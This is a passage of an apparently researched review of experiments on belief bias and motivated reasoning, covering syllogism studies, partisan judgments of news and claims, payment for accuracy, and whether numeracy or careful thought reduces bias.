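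Rotello and Heit apply the same reasoning to another common measure of belief bias, the percentage of correct answers. In the 2010 experiment, people were right 77% of the time when belief and logic pointed to the same answer and 54% of the time when they conflicted. The first figure averages the acceptance rate for valid arguments with believable conclusions and the rejection rate for invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. The second averages the other two cells. With H for the share of valid arguments accepted and F for the share of invalid ones, the two averages are equal only if:

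H(believable) + F(believable) = H(unbelievable) + F(unbelievable)

If half the arguments are valid, people who accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones will always do worse when belief and logic conflict, however well they reason. Earlier brain-imaging studies linked activity in the right prefrontal cortex to success at overcoming this conflict. Rotello and Heit argue that the activity may instead reflect how differently people respond to believable and unbelievable conclusions.

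### The reply and the reanalysis

The psychologists Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen defended the older view in 2011 by reanalyzing the 2010 data with a more elaborate version of the guessing account. According to Trippas's doctoral thesis, *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (2013), their model fit the data better than the signal detection model did, and it implied that belief affected the quality of reasoning. Dubé and colleagues responded with simulations showing that Klauer and Kellen's model could match a wider range of patterns. They said this flexibility explained its better fit, which would make the fit weaker evidence for the model.

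The results of Evans and colleagues are also hard to explain with a pure threshold account. Their average acceptance rates imply a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, so the difference remains even after accounting for the curve in signal detection theory. But most of their students judged only one argument of each kind, and estimates from averages can be misleading.

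Trippas, Kellen and colleagues give an example of how averaging can mislead. Two people each have a d′ of 1, but one has a strict threshold and accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, while the other has a loose threshold and accepts 84% and 50%. Their average acceptance rates are 57% and 28%, which imply a d′ of only 0.76. If people's thresholds varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, averaging could make their reasoning about believable conclusions look worse.

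To avoid this, they reanalyzed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies, using a model that allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. The team included Dubé and Kellen, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute. They found that believability did not generally affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. A new experiment in which people chose among several arguments supported this conclusion.

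This reanalysis is the best evidence on the question because it covers nearly all the studies that collected confidence ratings. But an average effect near zero can hide effects in particular cases. In the first experiment of *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The reanalysis also found signs that the effect depends on reasoning ability.

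### How strong an argument feels

If truth sensitivity is equal for believable and unbelievable conclusions, people might be lowering their threshold for believable ones. Or they might hold every argument to the same standard but feel that arguments with believable conclusions are stronger. As with familiar headlines, people's answers fit either explanation, so Trippas, Kellen and colleagues decline to describe the bias as a shift in threshold.

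If a believable conclusion lowers people's threshold for accepting an argument, telling them to apply the same standard to every argument may reduce the bias. If it changes how strong the argument feels, this advice may help less, because people may already think they are following it.

In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) looked for a situation where the two explanations predict different results. In their first experiment, 38 students judged arguments with a mix of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones.

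The researchers reasoned that if belief makes arguments feel stronger, the bias should disappear in the second experiment. Every argument would feel stronger than it should to the students who saw only believable conclusions. These students would have no reason to set their threshold differently relative to those arguments, so they would accept about as many as the other group did. If belief instead lowers the threshold, the bias should remain.

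| Conclusions | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, believable | 83% | 56% |
| Mixed, unbelievable | 71% | 37% |
| Separate groups, believable | 82% | 58% |
| Separate groups, unbelievable | 75% | 34% |

The bias was about as large in separate groups as in the mixed list, though neither experiment produced a reversal. Stephens and colleagues conclude that belief lowers the threshold, and the journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

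The test assumes that students adjusted their standard for accepting an argument to the arguments they saw. They could instead have arrived with a fixed standard, or formed one during the four abstract practice problems that everyone did first. Arguments with believable conclusions would then meet the standard more often simply because they felt stronger, even when separate groups judged the believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the first experiment, where students saw both kinds of conclusion, a model based on felt strength also fit the results acceptably.

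The results also don't settle whether truth sensitivity was the same for both kinds of conclusion. Stephens and colleagues fitted a model to the confidence ratings and found no difference in either experiment. But the acceptance rates in the separate groups imply a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.1 for unbelievable ones, so the finding depends on the model.

### Comparing two arguments side by side

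Another way to separate the explanations is to remove the threshold for accepting an argument. If people know that exactly one of two arguments is valid and have to choose it, they cannot accept both or reject both, so they only have to decide which is better.

*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) at first found no belief bias. If the paired conclusions were equally believable, belief gave people no reason to choose one over the other, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer a believable conclusion to an unbelievable one.

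Trippas's thesis reports experiments on both cases in detail. In the first experiment, the two arguments in each pair had the same conclusion. The 20 students in the analysis chose the valid argument 69% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 71% when it was unbelievable. This suggests that believable conclusions did not make them reason much worse. Because each pair shared a conclusion, the experiment could not show whether students preferred believable ones.

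In the second experiment, some pairs had a valid argument with a believable conclusion and an invalid argument with an unbelievable one. Other pairs had the reverse. Someone who always chose the believable conclusion would be right about every pair of the first kind and wrong about every pair of the second. The 30 students in the analysis were right 67% of the time on each kind.

One possible explanation was that the matched pairs, which were still in the experiment, had taught students to ignore belief. The third experiment left out these pairs and again found no clear bias. The 21 students in the analysis were right 71% of the time when belief favored the valid argument and 68% when it favored the invalid one.

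These groups were small, so a modest bias could have gone undetected. But if believable conclusions made arguments feel enough stronger to explain the 2010 results, the bias should have been very large. With a d′ of 0.87 and an extra 0.68 of felt strength for believable conclusions, people who chose whichever argument felt stronger would be right about 86% of the time when belief favored the valid argument, but only 55% of the time when it favored the invalid one. The observed difference was nowhere near that large.

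Trippas suspected that the format had changed how people reasoned. When people judge one argument, they often start with the conclusion and work back to the premises. When they see two arguments side by side, they may compare the premises instead. The comparison was easy here because the two arguments often differed only in the order of their terms.

A fourth experiment tested this by first showing students only the two conclusions. They then clicked on an argument to see its premises, which disappeared when they clicked on the other one. The 52 students in the analysis chose the valid argument 77% of the time when both conclusions were unbelievable and 72% of the time when both were believable. They still had no clear preference for believable conclusions, since they were right 77% of the time when only the valid argument had a believable conclusion and 73% when only the invalid one did.

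The difference between 77% and 72% supports the older view that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. It was only just large enough to distinguish from chance, but Trippas, Verde and Handley found it again in two further experiments, where it depended on people's cognitive ability and thinking style. The effect is much smaller than the usual gap in acceptance rates, so worse reasoning seems to explain at most a small part of ordinary belief bias.

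Comparing arguments side by side could help reduce belief bias, but these conditions were unusually favorable. The students knew that exactly one argument was valid, and both arguments used the same terms. Someone comparing two answers from an AI system usually has neither advantage.

### Political and everyday arguments

People can have a stake in a political conclusion as well as a prior belief about it. Anup Gampa and colleagues reported three studies in 2019 in which liberals and conservatives judged the logic of syllogisms that supported liberal or conservative beliefs. Both groups often based their judgments on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Each group was better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's beliefs but had trouble recognizing valid ones.

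People may find more flaws in the other side's arguments because they reason more carefully about arguments they dislike, or simply because they set a stricter threshold for accepting them. A stricter threshold would make them reject more valid arguments too, so finding more flaws is a sign of better reasoning only if they don't also reject more of the other side's valid arguments.

Few everyday arguments are syllogisms, and most are stronger or weaker rather than simply valid or invalid. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) studied such everyday arguments and found that prior beliefs had more influence than an argument's actual quality on how good people thought it was.

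As with headlines, the comparison depends on the examples used. People would presumably pay more attention to quality if they were choosing between a careful argument and an absurd one.

It is also harder to say when relying on a prior is a mistake than it is with syllogisms. For example, someone might argue that hiring more police reduces crime because crime fell after a city hired more. This assumes that nothing else caused the fall. A person with good evidence from other cities that police reduce crime has reason to find that assumption plausible, while a person with evidence to the contrary has reason to look for another cause. They could reasonably disagree about how strong the argument is, even if neither wants a particular answer to be right.

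Researchers could investigate this by asking people how plausible they find both an argument's conclusion and its unstated assumptions. If people who found the assumptions equally plausible still rated the argument differently depending on whether they agreed with its conclusion, a reasonable use of priors would be a less likely explanation for their ratings.

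## Does wanting a claim to be true make people believe it?

People are somewhat more likely to believe a claim they want to be true, at least if it reflects on them or their party. The effect is modest in the experiments that isolate it best. When people know little about the subject, it may still be enough to make them believe a false claim they like more readily than a true one they dislike, because even a small bias can then outweigh their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

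Comparing believers with nonbelievers does not isolate the effect of wanting a claim to be true, because the two groups also differ in other ways. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that some people believed could treat COVID-19, despite the evidence against it. In two experiments, believers and nonbelievers read evidence about either hydroxychloroquine or "Drug A". Believers were more likely to endorse hydroxychloroquine, as a theory of motivated reasoning would predict, but they were also more likely to endorse Drug A and, in the second experiment, a treatment unrelated to COVID-19.

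The believers had no existing belief about Drug A to defend. They may accept treatments on weaker evidence than other people do. Wishful thinking about hydroxychloroquine could still explain part of the difference, but without Drug A it would have been easy to attribute the whole difference to wishful thinking.

### Loyalty to an invented team

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski avoided this problem in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* by giving people a new group loyalty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, American adults took a sham personality test that supposedly showed whether they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the assignment was random. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

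Participants were assigned to teams at random, so members of Team Spain had no more reason than members of Team Greece to know about Spain. Yet across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their own team than for other statements. The identity view predicts this result, and differences in prior knowledge cannot explain it.

However, participants may not have believed their own answers. Someone who doesn't know which country has more Nobel laureates loses little accuracy by guessing in her group's favor. She might also answer that way because she thinks the researchers expect it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Signal detection theory cannot rule out either possibility, because answering "true" for either reason lowers the measured threshold just as a sincere belief would.

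The sham test could also have changed people's expectations through reasonable inference from false information rather than wishful thinking. Someone told that her personality suits Team Spain might infer that Spaniards resemble her and, if she thinks well of herself, expect good things of Spain. This seems a weak explanation for beliefs about Nobel Prizes, but openly assigning teams by coin toss would rule it out.

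However, people have very little at stake in an invented team. They wouldn't lose friends for doubting Spain's scientific record, yet their thresholds still moved. Loyalty to a real party could have a larger effect.

### News with nothing to learn from

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler kept people's real party loyalties and designed messages whose direction should not affect an accurate judge, whatever the judge already believed. In one question, participants learned that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and then estimated the rate in 2016. They had to give the median of their beliefs, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

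Suppose a participant guessed 50. She then saw a message that the answer was greater than 50, or that it was less. The message came from a source chosen at random, either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. She had to estimate the chance that the message came from True News, which is the same as the chance that it was true.

If she cared only about accuracy, her estimate of the chance that the message came from True News would not depend on which message she saw. True News sends "greater" if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends "greater" if it is below 50. She has just said that these are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her guess already reflects what she knew about crime. A tendency to give evidence too little weight would not change her estimate either, because the message contains no evidence about its source. But a Republican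 who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama may trust "greater" more than "less", and a Democrat may do the opposite.

The main analysis covers 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other and answered questions on nine political topics in 2018. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true if it favored their party, or roughly 62% compared with 53%. Their trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The partisan gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and a second experiment a year later confirmed the main result. The gap was larger for stronger partisans, and the results imply that it would be about 14 points for someone who rated one party 100 out of 100 and the other 0.

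These figures give a rough idea of how strong the wish is. A probability of 62% means odds of 1.63, and 53% means odds of 1.12, so the odds were about 1.45 times as high for a welcome message as for an unwelcome one. Suppose a judge has a wish of this strength and no expectation about which claims are true. With the wish in place of the payoff ratio, the formula for the best threshold gives:

congruence bias = ln(1.45) / d′ = 0.37 / d′

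This is larger than d′ only if d′ is below about 0.61. Without the wish, a judge with a d′ of 0.61 and a neutral threshold would accept 62% of true claims and 38% of false ones. So wishful thinking this large could cause a reversal by itself only if judges found it hard to tell true claims from false ones. For the strongest partisans, whose gap is 14 points, d′ would have to be below about 0.76.

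In the experiment, participants trusted false messages about politics more than true ones, by 6 points. According to Thaler, someone who guesses too high often does so because she wants the answer to be high, so she is more inclined to trust a false message that it is even higher than a true message that it is lower. Participants did not trust false messages more on neutral topics. This reversal may be rarer outside the experiment, where people can use what they know to judge a message.

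Thaler also tested whether participants were misreporting their beliefs only to support their party. Half of them guessed the answer again after seeing the message. Someone who had skewed her first guess to make a political point would have had no reason to move it further in the same direction. But participants followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and differences in how much they trusted the messages explained nearly all of this gap.

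People may also have made their first guess in haste, then thought of more facts that favored their party when they reached the next page. Given everything they now remembered, a welcome message would be more likely to be true. Thaler notes that people spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average. That doesn't rule this out, because partisans could have recalled favorable facts whichever message they saw.

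### Good news and flattering news

Finding a claim pleasant does not seem to be enough to make people believe it. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same design with more than 1,500 people. On questions about matters such as infant mortality and five-year survival among children with a form of leukemia, people trusted good news 0.2 percentage points less than bad news (standard error 0.7), so there was no sign of wishful thinking. But they trusted news that suited their party 5.3 points more than news that didn't. They also trusted news that they had done better than expected on the quiz 8.5 points more than news that they had done worse.

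In a survey, most people expected welcome news about politics, personal performance and the world to make others happier. They expected news about politics and performance to bias people's judgment, but not good news about the world. Thaler concludes that people will distort evidence to keep a belief only if it does more than make them happy, for example by supporting their self-image or helping them persuade others. This fits the identity view better than the idea that people believe whatever makes them feel best.

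People can also think wishfully about threats to themselves. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments, the 1,714 participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it was linked to a shock or loss. The bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous, as Kunda's theory predicts, and it disappeared when participants could only gain money. Paying more for accuracy helped only when effort could make the pattern less ambiguous.

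### Paying people to be right

As with the inauguration photographs, some partisans may call a claim that flatters their side true even though they know it is false. Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they believe.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje and colleagues asked participants to judge 16 headlines and offered some of them 50 cents for getting at least 13 right or $1 for at least 15. The table pools four experiments with about 2,100 people.

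| Headlines | Accepted without payment | Accepted with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent truths | 61.9% | 66.9% |
| Congruent falsehoods | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Incongruent truths | 37.4% | 51.7% |
| Incongruent falsehoods | 12.4% | 15.5% |

People accepted headlines that favored their own party more often than headlines that favored the other party. Payment reduced the average gap from 22 percentage points to 15.5, or by about 30%. Most of the change came from true headlines that favored the other party. Conservatives accepted an average of 1.14 out of 4 of these without payment and 1.83 with it, about the same as unpaid liberals (1.78). Even without payment, people accepted true headlines that favored the other party more often than false headlines that favored their own, but only by about 5 percentage points.

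Payment can change answers in ways other than making them more sincere, so the 30% of the bias that disappeared wasn't necessarily insincere, and the rest wasn't necessarily sincere. Payment may make people think harder, and paid participants did spend slightly longer on each headline, 16.3 seconds compared with 14.4. They may also have guessed what fact-checkers would say, since the instructions said that fact-checkers' verdicts determined the correct answers. The names of news outlets could have helped them guess. Without those names, payment no longer clearly raised acceptance of incongruent truths, although it reduced the overall bias by about the same amount.

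Rathje and colleagues also asked people whether they had been sincere. In one experiment, 4.5% of those not paid for accuracy admitted calling a headline true or false because they liked or disliked it. Even if all of them had accepted every congruent headline and rejected every incongruent one, this would have made the overall gap just under 4 points wider than the gap among paid participants, a little over half of the 6.7 points that payment removed. Others may have been insincere without admitting it. But payment barely changed how often people accepted congruent falsehoods, which would be surprising if unpaid participants had been endorsing many headlines they knew were false.

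Of those paid for accuracy, only 2.6% said they had gone against their real beliefs to earn the money.

In another part of the research, some participants could earn money both for judging accuracy and for identifying headlines that their own party would like. They accepted 46% of incongruent truths, compared with 56% among participants paid only for accuracy and 38% among those paid for neither. The competing goal seems to have undone much of the benefit of paying for accuracy. It may have given people a stake in the answer, or it may have divided their attention.

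Bias that remains when people are paid for correct answers is probably mostly sincere, but it could come from either a wish or a prior. If Kunda is right that people do not notice their own wishful reasoning, someone whose wishes led her to a false belief will expect to be paid for her answer, just as someone with a mistaken prior will.

### Unfamiliar claims

In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) used claims that few people were likely to have seen, because people can often recognize a false headline about a well-known event if they have a reason to try. They summarized 20 politically charged findings from academic journals in tweet-length messages, then altered half of the messages to contradict the findings. Across three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged the messages.

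In the first experiment, with 350 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The second experiment, with 402 people, raised both amounts to $1.50. Payment reduced the bias by 33.5% in the first experiment and 21.6% in the second, so most of it remained. In the second experiment, the remaining bias cost paid participants an average of $7.20, or 57% of their bonus.

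The table compares these results with those for familiar news. The last two columns are calculated from the pooled acceptance rates using the formulas from signal detection theory.

| Experiment | Congruent falsehoods accepted | Incongruent truths accepted | Congruence bias | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, unpaid | 32.3% | 37.4% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Rathje and colleagues, paid | 31.3% | 51.7% | 0.46 | 0.99 |
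| Stein and colleagues, first, unpaid | 52.1% | 40.0% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Stein and colleagues, first, paid | 41.8% | 46.5% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Stein and colleagues, second, unpaid | 51.2% | 33.0% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Stein and colleagues, second, paid | 44.8% | 38.6% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Without payment, participants accepted congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths in both experiments on unfamiliar claims. With a payment of 10 cents per claim, they no longer did so in the first experiment, but $1.50 per claim only reduced the gap in the second, from 18 points to 6. The experiments recruited participants through different websites, so this comparison does not show that larger payments work less well.

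The reversals are due more to ignorance than to unusually strong bias. In the first experiment, unpaid participants had a congruence bias of 0.71, only slightly higher than the 0.66 for familiar headlines, but their truth sensitivity was half as high. Paying participants narrowed the gap between thresholds and improved truth sensitivity.

These rates pool many people's answers to many claims, so a reversal in them does not mean that most individuals showed one. The figures for d′ and congruence bias are approximate. The results with payment are less certain than those without it. In the first experiment, similar comparisons between paid participants' acceptance rates had a margin of error of almost 5 points, about as large as the difference between a reversal and no reversal.

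Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the findings may be wrong or out of date. For example, a message about a decline in undocumented migrants had been true some years earlier, but the trend had since changed. They note that this does not affect their measure of bias, which compares how liberals and conservatives classify the same message. But if some of the "true" messages were false, participants may have been better at judging them than their scores suggest, which affects the reversal.

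People might use their politics only to break a tie when they are unsure of an answer. The third experiment, with 592 people, tested this by letting participants call a message false without gaining or losing money. In one version, calling a true message true earned $1.50 and calling a false message true cost 50 cents, so saying "true" paid if the message had more than a 25% chance of being true. In another version, the reward was 50 cents and the penalty was $1.50, so saying "true" paid only if the chance was above 75%.

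In the stricter version, bias fell by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones, compared with 27% and 36% in the more generous version. More than half of the bias therefore remained even when a wrong answer of "true" lost participants three times as much as a right one earned. If bias had only swayed participants when they were undecided, it should have nearly disappeared under these terms. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistaken beliefs.

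The experiment does not show where that confidence came from. The claims were new, but participants could have had strong beliefs about related subjects, such as immigration. They may have judged a new claim by whether it fit what they already thought, as an unbiased Bayesian would.

### Having to argue a side

If party loyalty makes people read an argument differently, a party endorsement should have more effect when they see it before the argument. Little and Nunnari tested this in their first experiment, on ballot propositions, with 1,500 Democrats and Republicans. An endorsement from participants' own party rather than the other party raised their support for a proposition by about 12 percentage points. Seeing the endorsement first did not increase this effect, and the results ruled out an increase of more than about 1 point.

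In the second experiment, about 1,500 people wrote arguments about three of the propositions. The researchers randomly chose which side each person argued for and offered a bonus for being more persuasive than another participant. Some people learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards.

People who learned their side afterwards were 7.1 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. Since they had already read the information, writing the argument may have persuaded them. For people who learned their side first, the difference was 4.7 points larger, which suggests that having a side changed how they read the information, as it may have done for the students in the mock lawsuit.

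Support for a ballot measure differs from belief in a factual claim, but Little and Nunnari also measured factual beliefs by paying people for accurate estimates of how many others would support each proposition. Having to argue for a proposition raised these estimates too, again more so for people who learned their side first. The effects were about half as large as those on people's own support.

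The reason may be attention rather than wanting the proposition to be good. Someone who has to write an argument will look for points she can use, and may give them more weight because she paid more attention to them. People's opinions did start to move towards their assigned side while they were still reading, which accounted for about half of the order effect. But they were not clearly better at remembering points that supported their side.

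The first experiment seems to conflict with Thaler's finding that party loyalty affects which messages people trust. The results may differ because the ballot propositions had supporters in both parties, so participants had little reason to care which answer was right. Thaler's questions often described a partisan dispute. For example, the one about murder rates began with the statement that some people thought the Obama administration had been too soft on crime.

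Kim's *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* offers some support for this explanation. Without emotional triggers, partisans found both welcome and unwelcome information persuasive. When Kim made a randomly chosen group of them feel adversarial, they became more dismissive of unwelcome information and disagreed more after considering the same evidence. Party loyalty may therefore affect judgment most when people feel they are in a contest with the other side.

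## Does more thought or ability protect a judge?

The identity and inattention views differ most in what they predict about people who reason well. The identity view implies that these people should be the most polarized, while the inattention view implies that they should be the hardest to fool, even with falsehoods that make their own side look good.

Most of the evidence suggests that more thought and greater ability make people better at telling true claims from false ones. But neither reliably reduces their preference for claims they welcome.

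### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known evidence that ability divides partisans comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Some saw a study of a cream for skin rashes, and others saw one comparing crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public.

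Here is a table of this kind, with numbers from an example in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*. Participants would not see the last column, because it makes the answer obvious.

| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

A larger share of patients got better without the cream than with it. Shares are the right comparison because more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not. At a glance, though, the cream seems to work, because 223 is much larger than 75 and also larger than 107. If the two column headings are swapped, the correct answer is that the cream helped.

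Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also varied the headings between participants, so in the gun version some people saw evidence that bans reduced crime and others saw evidence that bans increased it. Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly.

Participants also took a test of *numeracy*, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. About 75% of those in the top tenth read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun table right if the correct answer suited their politics than if it didn't. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about skin cream.

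Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people accept the answer a mental shortcut gives when they like it and do the harder calculation only when they don't. This resembles what Kruglanski calls freezing, in which people stop looking once they have an answer they want.

If this is right, the gap could widen with numeracy even if numerate people were no more biased than anyone else. Suppose all partisans start with the shortcut's wrong answer and check it 75% of the time if it is unwelcome and 30% of the time if it is welcome. Suppose also that highly numerate people always find the right answer when they check, while less numerate people find it 56% of the time. Highly numerate people will then be right 75% of the time when the correct answer is welcome and 30% when it is unwelcome, a gap of 45 percentage points. Less numerate people will be right 42% and 17% of the time, a gap of 25 points.

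In this example, numerate people are more polarized and also more accurate, whichever answer is correct. The real results were less encouraging, because numeracy helped very little when the correct answer was unwelcome. They were also imprecise, with an estimated difference between the two gaps of 20 points and a margin of error of 16.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later researchers did not find that numeracy widened the partisan gap. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce this effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

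Kahan and Peters suggested that the failed replications might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit but unlike the general public. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents American adults, after one of the original researchers agreed it was suitable. They kept the original numbers and randomly gave each participant a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

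Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to be right, and numeracy helped about as much when the correct answer was unwelcome (an estimated benefit of 0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111).

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. Political agreement made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although the contrast between the groups could be due to chance. Only the tax question produced a pattern like the original one, and that could also be due to chance.

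*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* also reports that people did better when the correct answer confirmed their political views, and that neither numeracy nor the difficulty of the problem changed this advantage. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected their bias towards the result they preferred.

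The study by Stagnaro and colleagues deserves the most weight because it was twice as large as the original and met the main objection to earlier replications. Stagnaro and colleagues also chose additional topics that pretests had shown to be highly polarizing. This counts against defending the original result by arguing that numeracy widens the gap only on issues that have come to symbolize group loyalty. Their results support Kahan's claim that politics biases how people read data, but not the claim that able people are more biased.

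### Able people and their priors

Even if able partisans did disagree more, the reason might be surprise rather than loyalty. A Democrat usually expects a gun ban to reduce crime, so she may check her arithmetic when a table seems to show the opposite. Checking is more likely to lead her to the right answer if she is good with numbers.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). In three studies, they statistically controlled for what people already believed about the facts of an issue. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more strongly among able people than among others. Prior beliefs fairly consistently had more influence on able people's reasoning.

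A judge's prior beliefs only partly excuse misreading the table. Her beliefs about guns don't affect what the table shows, just as beliefs about cigarettes don't affect whether a syllogism is valid. It is sensible to check a surprising answer, but a judge who checks only surprising answers will miss the errors that fit her beliefs.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched what they already believed, and the effect of political identity remained at about 8 points. Numeracy did not clearly strengthen the influence of priors either. So it is uncertain whether more able people rely more on their priors, and there is even weaker evidence that political loyalty sways them more.

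### Thinking harder about headlines

Batailler and colleagues reanalyzed the data from *Lazy, not biased* and found that people with higher reflection scores had greater truth sensitivity. Everyone's acceptance threshold was much lower for congruent headlines, and reflection scores were unrelated to the size of this bias.

Both views can therefore be partly right. The inattention view explains low truth sensitivity (d′), which improves with reflection, and the identity view explains why the acceptance threshold (c) differs between congruent and incongruent claims.

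Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested whether thinking itself helps, but they showed the false headlines with dubious outlets and the true ones with mainstream outlets. Extra thought might therefore have helped only by making people notice the outlet.

In four experiments with 2,423 people in total, Gawronski and colleagues showed headlines without naming the outlets. In the second experiment, 730 Democrats and Republicans saw true and false headlines. Some had seven seconds to give their first reaction to each, while others had unlimited time and were told to think carefully. Among people who judged whether the headlines were true, careful thought had a small effect on truth sensitivity, raising it by about 0.3 standard deviations, and no detectable effect on congruence bias.

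Careful thought might still reduce the bias modestly, but it probably would not remove most of it. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the average bias differed by about 12% between the fast and careful groups, and a difference of more than about 30% is hard to reconcile with the data.

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* fits this pattern. Among 760 people, a six-second limit reduced correct answers from 72.7% to 69.6%, and d′, a measure of how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17. The "response bias" in the title is the overall tendency to call headlines true or false, not the tendency to believe headlines that match one's politics. Political congruence still influenced answers under time pressure.

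Even a small gain in truth sensitivity can end a narrow reversal. A judge with a d′ of 0.8, a congruence bias of 0.9 and no overall tendency to accept or reject claims would accept 52% of congruent falsehoods and 48% of incongruent truths. If more time raised d′ by 0.26, roughly the effect in the time-pressure experiment, those figures would become 47% and 53%.

The same gain would not close the gap for the unfamiliar claims in Stein and colleagues' second experiment, where unpaid participants' congruence bias exceeded their average d′ by 0.47. People who don't know the relevant facts can't learn them just by thinking longer.

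A bias that survives careful thought could come from either a prior or loyalty. In the formula for the best threshold, a fixed prior or stake produces a congruence bias inversely proportional to d′, so a rise in d′ from 1.17 to 1.44 should shrink the bias by about 19% in either case. A change that small would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size.

### Sharing

People who were better at telling true headlines from false ones were no less biased. In Gawronski and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between truth sensitivity and congruence bias was 0.14 when people judged whether headlines were true and 0.05 when they decided what to share, and neither was clearly different from zero.

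When people decided what to share, truth made no detectable difference, but congruence bias was about as large as when they judged accuracy. If truth sensitivity is zero, any congruence bias is enough for a reversal. In the second experiment, it was unclear whether careful thought made sharing decisions more sensitive to truth.

### Confidence and personality

People who think they are good at spotting false news may be both better at it and more biased than others. In Gawronski and colleagues' first experiment, 77% of participants rated themselves above average at recognizing made-up news. Among those who judged whether headlines were true, people who rated themselves higher tended to have greater truth sensitivity (a correlation of 0.27) and greater congruence bias (0.25).

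Firm prior beliefs could explain the link with bias, since people who are sure how politics works can easily sort claims by whether they fit those beliefs. Pride could also explain it, if people who think highly of their own judgment are more reluctant to doubt their side. Participants rated themselves after judging the headlines, so some may have felt skilled because their politics made the answers seem obvious.

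Across the four experiments, congruence bias predicted belief in and sharing of falsehoods more strongly and reliably than truth sensitivity did. Part of this result comes from the calculation itself, because researchers compute both measures from the same answers that show which falsehoods people accept. Still, the result suggests that partisans differ enough in their bias for it to matter who is judging.

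It is hard to predict which people will be most biased. Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits and asked people to judge political claims in one study and claims about COVID-19 vaccines in another. In both, truth sensitivity was higher among people who scored well on reflection and on *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. It was lower among people prone to believe in conspiracies or find nonsense profound. No trait was reliably linked to congruence bias in both studies.

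Some of the traits were included to test explanations of the bias. If people accept welcome claims to protect their self-image or their place in a group, the bias should be stronger in those with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong. If it comes from firm priors, it should be weaker in people who readily admit they might be wrong. The lack of reliable links between these traits and the bias counts against both explanations, but not decisively. The first study aimed for only about 250 people, so it could have missed weak links, and general traits may be poor measures of how strongly someone feels about a particular issue.

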